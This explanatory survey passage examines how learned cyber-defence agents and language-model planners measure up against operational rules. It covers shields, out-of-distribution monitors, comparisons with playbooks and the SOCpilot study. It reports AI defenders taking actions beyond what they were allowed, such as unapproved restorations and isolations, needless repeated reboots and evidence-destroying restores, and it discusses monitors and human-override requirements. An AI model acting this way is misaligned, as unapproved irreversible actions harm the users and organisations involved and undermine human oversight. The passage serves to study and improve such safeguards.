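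Sampling is practical for moderately rare breaches. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2025) needed almost 27 hours to run 10,000 episodes of CAGE Challenge 2 with 100 steps each. At that speed, 3,000 episodes take about eight hours. Showing that the breach rate is below one in a million would take roughly 11 months on the same machine, although an analyst could spread the work over many machines.

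The larger problem is that the 3,000 episodes test one policy against only one attacker. Suppose the defender in the earlier example, which breaks a rule only when three particular alerts are on together, does so in one episode in 10,000 against the B-line attacker. It would probably pass the test. But an intruder who discovered the pattern could trigger the three alerts on purpose and make the defender break the rule every time.

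Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, studied a related change in CAGE Challenge 2. They gave the attacker two new options: flooding a machine with traffic, which can distract the defender, and using a stealthy exploit that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit. They trained attackers against two existing defenders, then retrained the defenders against those attackers. Retraining significantly improved the defenders' rewards and reduced the attackers' success, and the defenders remained robust against the original scripted attackers.

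Potteiger and colleagues did not measure compliance with operational rules, but their method suggests a better test. An analyst could train an attacker that is rewarded when the defender breaks a rule, and then sample episodes of the defender against that attacker. If the attacker succeeds, the analyst has found a real weakness. A failure would not put a firm upper limit on the breach rate, because another attacker might still succeed.

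### Blocking actions that would break a rule

A team can also use a shield, a program that lets the policy propose any action but blocks forbidden ones while the agent runs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes one way to build a shield.

 They compute a risk for every action in every state of a model:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest possible probability of a breach from s′)

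where the sum runs over the next states s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is at or below a threshold that the user sets. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

In the earlier example, restoring the server at once has a risk of 1. Analysing it has a risk of 0, and so does waiting, because the defender can still analyse the server afterwards. With a threshold of 0, the shield blocks only the immediate Restore, and the breach rate falls from 14% to zero. A pre-shield removes the forbidden action before the policy chooses, so the policy analyses the server two-thirds of the time and waits otherwise. A post-shield replaces a forbidden action after the policy chooses it. If the replacement is Analyse, the probability of analysing rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

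Pranger and Könighofer can also build shields for the worst case, in which an opponent chooses its moves to cause a breach. They demonstrated this with an agent on a grid that had to reach a goal while avoiding a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent learned to do so quickly, while the opponent kept catching the unshielded one throughout training. A worst-case guarantee is more useful against an adaptive intruder than a sampled average, but it covers only the opponent moves included in the model. A shield built before someone added the stealthy exploit to the model would not account for it.

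Shields need a model and a way to match each observation to one of the model's states. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that building the model can take considerable effort and that their current method works only for small state spaces. In network defence, matching observations to states is also difficult because the same alert can appear whether the attacker has limited or root access.

Many operational rules avoid this difficulty. To enforce "obtain approval before isolating a production machine", a shield needs the approval record and the list of production machines but not the attacker's true position, so a few lines of ordinary code could do it. Deadline rules require more planning because the shield has to force an action at the last permitted step. If that action conflicts with an approval rule, the shield's fallback determines which rule the defender breaks.

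In *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021) tried a form of enforcement by putting a constraint solver inside a defender's decision loop. The solver checked safety and security requirements and steered the agent's learning towards actions that met them. In a simulated cyber-physical system, where computers control physical equipment, the agent defeated varied attack strategies in 99% of cases.

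A shield is often a table with thousands of entries, which is no easier to read than the policy. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues use decision trees to explain the shield. They sort states into four categories: safe (every action is allowed), critical (only some are), dangerous (every action is too risky, but no breach has happened yet) and unsafe (the breach has happened). The first tree shows which category the current state belongs to, and the second shows which actions the shield allows there. For a blocked action, a third tree shows how it could lead to a breach even if the agent acted as safely as possible afterwards.

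In the largest driving example from Rieder and colleagues, the shield had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the first tree had 57 and the second averaged about 45. The reduction in size was much smaller in simple tasks. These trees reproduce the shield exactly, so they avoid the fidelity problem of trees copied from a policy. They explain why the shield blocked an action, but not why the policy proposed it. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes and have not yet run a user study.

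### Flagging unfamiliar situations

A monitor can look for signs that the defender is operating outside the conditions it was trained in. Samaddar and colleagues built one for a CAGE 2 defender. They recorded the defender's observations and actions in 10,000 episodes against each of the two active attackers. While the defender runs, the monitor compares each change from one observation to the next with those records and flags changes that were too rare in training.

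The number of episodes flagged depends heavily on the monitor's threshold. When the monitor flagged only changes that never occurred in training, it raised a flag in 15 of 1,000 new episodes against Meander and one of 1,000 against B-line. When it also flagged changes with a recorded probability below 1 in 100,000, it did so in all 1,000 episodes against Meander and 782 against B-line. Samaddar and colleagues therefore used the first setting.

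With that setting, the monitor detected a switch from Meander to B-line at the next step. It also detected the switch when the researchers had removed all of the defender's information about B-line, although it then raised many more flags per episode. The monitor is useful against an attacker who visibly changes tactics, but an intruder whose moves produce familiar observations would not trigger it.

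The monitor treats familiar situations as safe. It would never flag a defender for destroying evidence if the defender had routinely done so during training, because the monitor has no information about the rule. When it does flag a situation, the defender restores the affected machine to a "safe" state, which in a real incident could break the rule by wiping the disk before anyone has copied it. Samaddar and colleagues write that a trustworthy agent should hand unfamiliar situations to human experts, which would be a better response for a team with a rule about evidence.

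## What comparisons with operational rules have shown

Researchers have compared automated defenders with written rules in two ways. Some turn a playbook into a second defender and measure which earns the higher return. Others count how often a defender's actions, or a proposed plan, would break the rules. A learned defender could outscore a playbook and still break its rules, for instance by wiping servers before anyone has saved the evidence.

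### Playbooks as rivals

Mern, Hatch and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison in *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems*, using a simulated industrial plant with 33 computers and 50 controllers that run the equipment. The attacker starts with one computer, spreads quietly, and eventually tries to disrupt or destroy the controllers. Each step represents an hour, and an episode can last 5,000 steps, or about seven months.

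The playbook defender has a fixed response to each of three kinds of alert. Most real playbooks leave the crucial decisions to an analyst, but this one was fully automatic and therefore faster. Mern and colleagues ran 100 episodes with each defender:

| Defender | Return | Controllers offline at the end | Disruption caused per step | Compromised computers, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 2,149.9 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
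| Playbook | 2,142.6 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Semi-random | 2,071.9 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Hand-written expert rules | 1,970.5 | 5.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The learned defender caused nearly 30% less disruption than the playbook, but their returns differ by only 0.3% because disruption has a weight of just 0.1 in the return.

The learned defender also had better information than the playbook. It used a filter that combined past alerts into an estimate of each computer's condition, while the playbook responded to one alert at a time. The expert rules used the same filter and did worst, so better information alone was not enough to perform well. Still, a playbook designed around the filter would have been a fairer comparison.

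The learned defender's advantage grew when the attacker changed. Against a faster attacker not used in training, it still lost no controllers, while the playbook lost an average of 0.45 per episode. When the attacker became better at hiding, both defenders eventually failed, but the playbook failed sooner.

In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender for three days on a network of eight virtual machines with real software and simulated users. They compared it with a fixed policy that they wrote themselves, based on standard advice on deceiving attackers. At the start of each episode, the fixed policy sets up a fake login service on one public server and plants a bait file on an internal one. It isolates any machine where someone touches a decoy or where an alert indicates that the attacker is gaining more control. If the isolated machine then stays quiet, the policy reboots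 it once.

They used two scripted attackers. The cautious one abandons a machine as soon as anything looks fake, and the opportunistic one often carries on.

| Defender | Average score, cautious attacker | Average score, opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | −48 | −38 |
| Fixed deception rules | −138 | −88 |
| Random actions | −152 | −242 |
| Does nothing | −178 | −285 |

The fixed rules did little better than random actions against the cautious attacker, so beating them is a modest achievement. A playbook that a security team had tested and revised might have been much harder to beat.

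The learned defender performed well on average, but it also did some things that a security manager would probably object to. While it was still unclear which attacker it faced, it sometimes isolated and rebooted machines repeatedly, which disrupted users for no benefit. Du and Kiekintveld have not yet counted how often this happened. A rule such as "do not isolate a machine again without a new alert" would make these cases easy to count.

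### A trial in which doing nothing often won

Nyberg and colleagues included a comparison with human operators and looked closely at when a defender should leave the network alone. The other studies lack these or cover them only partly. In the two-hour episodes, a defender received new alerts every 30 seconds. It could power off a machine or block the machine's traffic with other parts of the network, but it could not undo either step.

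An outside party had rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every step, the defender lost points equal to the combined confidentiality and integrity ratings of each machine the attacker controlled. It also lost the availability rating of each machine it had shut down, or half that rating for each machine it had blocked. For the payroll server, for example, the defender lost 7 points per step if the attacker controlled it and 5 if it was shut down. A defender that shut it down on a false alarm at the start of an episode would therefore lose about 1,200 points over 240 steps.

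The two learned defenders differed in their training. One trained with perfect alerts, and the other with "noise", meaning that 1% of alerts were false and 1% of attack steps went unreported. The table gives their mean returns:

| Defender | Wide-ranging attacker, no users | Wide-ranging attacker, with users | Targeted attacker, no users | Targeted attacker, with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −11,020 | −10,875 | −2,904 | −2,883 |
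| Hand-written rule | −11,586 | −12,157 | −4,721 | −9,525 |
| Learned, perfect alerts | −12,422 | −14,270 | −6,307 | −13,205 |
| Learned, noisy alerts | −7,779 | −8,597 | −3,214 | −5,812 |
| People | – | −2,875 | – | −2,956 |

Doing nothing beat both the hand-written rule and the defender trained with perfect alerts in all four conditions. Against the targeted attacker, it also beat the defender trained with noise. Of the three people who faced that attacker, only one did better than doing nothing, and their average was slightly worse. The targeted attacker ignored machines that were not on its way to the payroll server, so it took over few valuable machines and an unnecessary shutdown could easily do more damage than the attack.

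Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the learned defenders were more efficient overall than the hand-written rule, but only the defender trained with noise had a lower total cost than the rule. The defender trained without noise kept the attacker out most effectively, but it shut down so much of the network that it did worse than the rule in every condition. Training with noise reduced the total cost by 37% to 56%, although false-alarm rates were higher in the trial than in training. But results against the wide-ranging attacker varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 5,000 points for the noise-trained defender.

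The case for doing nothing depends on how the organisation values security and availability. Suppose it multiplied all losses from the attack by k and left the cost of shutdowns unchanged. With users present and the targeted attacker, the noise-trained defender lost 1,655 points to the attack and 4,157 to its own actions. It would match doing nothing when

2,883k = 1,655k + 4,157, so k ≈ 3.4

Attack losses would therefore have to count more than three times as much for this defender to be worth running. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.25 without users and 1.1 for the people. Nyberg and colleagues say attack costs would need to be roughly 30% higher for any of their automated defenders to be worthwhile, which fits the runs without users but not those with them.

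For several rounds, the attack software was malfunctioning, and the researchers thought their defenders were stopping it. They discovered the problem only when they ran the attack against the do-nothing defender.

Researchers wrote the comparison rules in all three studies, as they did for the hand-written CAGE Challenge 4 defenders described earlier. The results therefore don't show how a learned defender would compare with an organisation's own playbook.

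### SOCpilot: rules as a standard

Barbieri and colleagues used rules as a standard, but they tested language models rather than a reinforcement-learning policy. They took 200 closed incidents from the security operations centre of a financial-sector organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 received a summary of each incident and proposed a list of actions for an analyst to review. Each model did this twice for each incident, once with the rules in its instructions and once without, which produced 800 plans.

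The models could choose from five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator passwords, block an outgoing address, and restore a machine. An ordinary program, the verifier, then checked each plan against four rules and repaired it. Because the program follows fixed steps, the same plan always gets the same result.

| Rule | Repair | Violations in the 800 plans |
|---|---|---|
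| Isolate a machine that shows a reverse shell | Add the isolation | 0 |
| Collect evidence before restoring a machine | Add the evidence collection | 0 |
| Get approval before restoring a machine | Delete the restoration | 431 |
| Get approval before isolating a machine | Delete the isolation | 35 |

The share of plans with at least one violation depended on the model and on whether it had the rules:

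| Source of the plan | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Human analysts | 0% | – |

Giving Claude the rules increased the number of unapproved restorations it proposed from 65 to 173. Barbieri and colleagues did not establish why, but a rule about restoring machines may have made the model more likely to suggest restoring them. The result was stable, with the total number of unapproved restorations staying between 422 and 435 in three reruns. Newer models have since replaced both models, so the rates may no longer be typical, but the experiment is good evidence that a model can be given the rules and still propose actions that break them.

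Only the two approval rules produced violations. The reverse-shell rule never applied. The result for the evidence rule is a little more informative, because no plan put restoration ahead of evidence collection.

The human score of zero is much weaker evidence. Barbieri and colleagues used a table to translate 1,147 recorded tasks into the five actions. None translated into restoring a machine, so the analysts could not break the rule on restoring. For isolation, the approvals came from the same table, not from a log of supervisors' approvals, so the score does not show that the analysts always obtained approval.

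The models proposed 431 restorations and 35 isolations that did not appear in the analysts' records for the same incidents, and these numbers exactly match the numbers of violations. The verifier seems to have counted a restoration or isolation as unapproved whenever the analyst had not taken that action. If so, the violation rate measures how often a model's choices about these two actions differed from the analyst's, which is not quite the same as how often it broke a rule. The models also had no action for requesting approval, and an analyst who received a plan could still have approved the restoration.

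The verifier deleted all 466 unapproved actions, which guarantees compliance with the approval rules, so the absence of violations afterwards is not a separate finding. Barbieri and colleagues also report that the deletions did not reduce coverage, the share of the analyst's actions that a plan included, which averaged between 74% and 81%. But coverage could not have fallen if the analysts had taken none of the deleted actions. Nobody carried out the plans, so we do not know whether the repaired versions would have resolved the incidents. Barbieri and colleagues tried keeping the 466 actions and referring them to a person, which would probably be more useful to a team that sometimes needs to restore machines.

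### What would carry over to a learned policy

The verifier needs only a list of actions, the rules, and a record of approvals, so an analyst could give it the trace of a reinforcement-learning defender if the simulator had matching actions and an approver. The analyst could also follow the practice of publishing the rules, the translation table, and the number of violations for each rule.

The verifier's repairs would not work on a recorded trace of a learned defender's actions. A language model's plan is complete before anyone acts on it, so the verifier can delete a step without changing the others. If it deleted a Restore at step 21 of a defender's trace, the intruder would still be on the machine at step 22, and the rest of the trace would describe events that could no longer have happened. Researchers would have to block the action while the defender was running, as a shield does, and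 then measure the new return.

Violation rates are not comparable either. SOCpilot's plans drew on only five actions, while a CAGE 2 episode can have 100 steps. A defender with an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step would break it at least once in about 63% of 100-step episodes (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

This kind of network defender has no prompt to which a team could add the rules. The closest equivalent is to penalise violations during training. Like a prompt, a penalty may change how often the policy chooses an action, but it does not guarantee that the policy will follow the rules, so a team would still have to check the resulting behaviour.

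### Turning a learned policy into a playbook

A team can try to write a new playbook from a learned policy instead of checking the policy against an existing one. Bierbrauer, Schabinger and colleagues (2023), working at the US Military Academy at West Point and a partner company, tried this in *Autonomous Cyber Warfare Agents*. Their agent looks for scans by Nmap, a common tool for mapping networks. A separate program scores how unusual each packet of network traffic is, and the agent uses the score to decide what to do.

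Reporting a real scan or correctly dismissing a harmless packet earned 2.5 points, and a wrong verdict lost 15. A careful investigation always found the right answer and earned 5 points minus a penalty for the time it took. After training, the researchers plotted the agent's choice for each score and read a playbook from the chart:

| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | Treat the packet as harmless |
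| 4 to 7.5 | Investigate carefully |
| Above 7.5 | Report the packet as malicious |

Anyone can review these instructions, and a manager who wanted fewer false reports could raise the upper limit from 7.5 to 8. But the limits depend on the rewards as well as on what the agent learned about scans. Suppose an investigation has a time penalty of 3, so that it earns 2 points. If p is the probability that a packet belongs to a scan, reporting it immediately is better when

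2.5p − 15(1 − p) > 2, so p > 97%

Bierbrauer and colleagues first considered a reward of 5 for a correct verdict, which would lower this threshold to 85%. They reduced the reward because the agent was not investigating enough doubtful cases. The middle row of the playbook therefore partly reflects their view of how often to investigate. They also set the action by hand for a few scores that were too rare to learn from.

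The learned agent made no errors in several hours of testing. Bierbrauer and colleagues expect the playbook to do almost as well, but they did not test this, which would be easy to do.

The method works because the agent's first decision depends on a single number. No comparable chart exists for a CAGE 2 defender with 52 input bits and 145 actions, so a team would first need one of the surrogates described earlier. The West Point playbook also ends when the agent reports a scan, so people would have to add steps for containment, approval and whom to inform before a security team could use it for a whole incident.

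Other systems produce playbooks without a reinforcement-learning policy. *IC-SECURE* (2023) describes a neural network that recommends the next step while an expert writes a playbook for a new type of alert. The system in *AgentSOC* (2026) assembles its own response steps, then checks them against compliance requirements and limits on business impact. It sends high-impact playbooks to analysts and starts the others in a dry run, with a log and a way to reverse them. A playbook extracted from a learned policy could go through the same review.

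### What a violation can mean

When a defender breaks a rule, the policy is not necessarily at fault. There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is wrong | The defender had the information and actions it needed to comply, and complying would have worked better | The policy |
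| The rule is outdated | Experienced staff review the incident and prefer the defender's action | The rule |
| The translation is faulty | Another reasonable version of the formula gives a different verdict | The formula |
| The simulator rewards the wrong thing | The policy earns more by breaking the rule because the reward leaves out a real cost | The reward, followed by retraining |

Take the earlier finding that about two-thirds of Restores by two CAGE 2 defenders hit machines where Remove would have been enough. A rough calculation suggests that **the policy** may be wrong even by the standard of its own reward. An immediate Restore costs 1 point. If the defender tries Remove first, it needs a Restore only when the attacker has root. Let q be the probability of that, and h the loss from the wasted step. If the defender can tell whether Remove worked, the average cost is

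q(1 + h)

In the recorded Restores, the chance q that Remove would have failed is at most about 0.35, so trying Remove first loses fewer points on average unless the step wasted by a failed Remove loses more than roughly 1.9 points (h). One extra step of root access loses less than that on any machine, but the wasted step might also bring the attacker closer to a successful Impact on the operational server. An analyst could settle the question by resetting the simulator to the moment before each Restore, trying Remove instead, and comparing the returns.

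The rule could also be wrong. A real intruder may leave a hidden way back into a machine, and Mern and colleagues' simulated attacker could survive a reboot or a password change. Some organisations may therefore prefer to rebuild a machine after any break-in. Bierbrauer and colleagues give the example of a playbook that re-images a workstation after someone attaches a forbidden thumb drive. A team with that playbook would probably not object to most of these Restores.

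How the rule is translated matters because the two-thirds figure depends on the attacker's true access. Many of the same Restores might pass the lenient version, which is based on the defender's evidence, but the published counts aren't enough to determine how many.

Finally, **the reward** gives every Restore the same penalty, whether the machine is a laptop or a company server, and has no penalty for lost evidence. Researchers could retrain the defenders with a higher penalty for restoring servers. If the share of unnecessary Restores then fell sharply, the original penalty would probably have been a large part of the cause.

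The figure alone therefore doesn't show that the policy is at fault. The translation of the rule is the easiest explanation to check, because an analyst can apply several versions of the rule to the same traces without retraining anything.

### Better strategies and predictable conduct

Judging learned defenders by playbooks may penalize the departures that make them useful. Mern and colleagues' defender protected the plant with less disruption than the playbook did, but a test that counted every difference from the playbook as an error would have lowered its score. Experienced analysts also depart from playbooks. Attackers may learn to trigger a fixed response on purpose or to stay just below its threshold.

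An organisation has to answer for what its automated defender does. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under defined conditions. Under this proposal, a defender may act alone only within an authorised scope. People must be able to interrupt it, reverse its actions, and reconstruct what happened from logs that reveal any tampering. An auditor can then give a pass or fail for each scenario. The proposal also includes a "safe harbour", a set of conditions an operator can meet to show it took due care.

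The defender's predictability also matters to the other people on the network. In an early version of Nyberg and colleagues' trial, the simulated users kept turning machines back on after the defender had shut them down. The researchers had to disable this behaviour, which they thought resembled how real users with poor security training act. In the same trial, the first version of the blocking action also stopped a blocked machine's alerts from reaching the defender, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on that machine. Checking the action against a rule that containment must not cut off monitoring would have exposed this problem before anyone calculated a return.

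Some designs try to limit what the learned policy can do. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the defender can move only along permitted paths and has a second, more conservative policy to counterbalance the first. The system measures how much the two policies disagree and uses the result to choose between them when the situation is uncertain.

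The accountability argument is strongest for actions that are hard to reverse or that interrupt other people's work, such as wiping a disk or shutting down a payroll server. It is much weaker for the order in which a defender examines machines or where it places decoys. A team could enforce approval and evidence rules for the disruptive actions and leave the other choices to the policy. Staff would then know what the defender will not do without permission, and its other moves would still be hard for an attacker to predict.

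None of these studies measured how much such limits would reduce a learned defender's performance. Researchers could test this by running the same defender with and without a shield that enforces an organisation's approval and evidence rules, with realistic approval delays. They could then compare the damage from attacks and the disruption to users.
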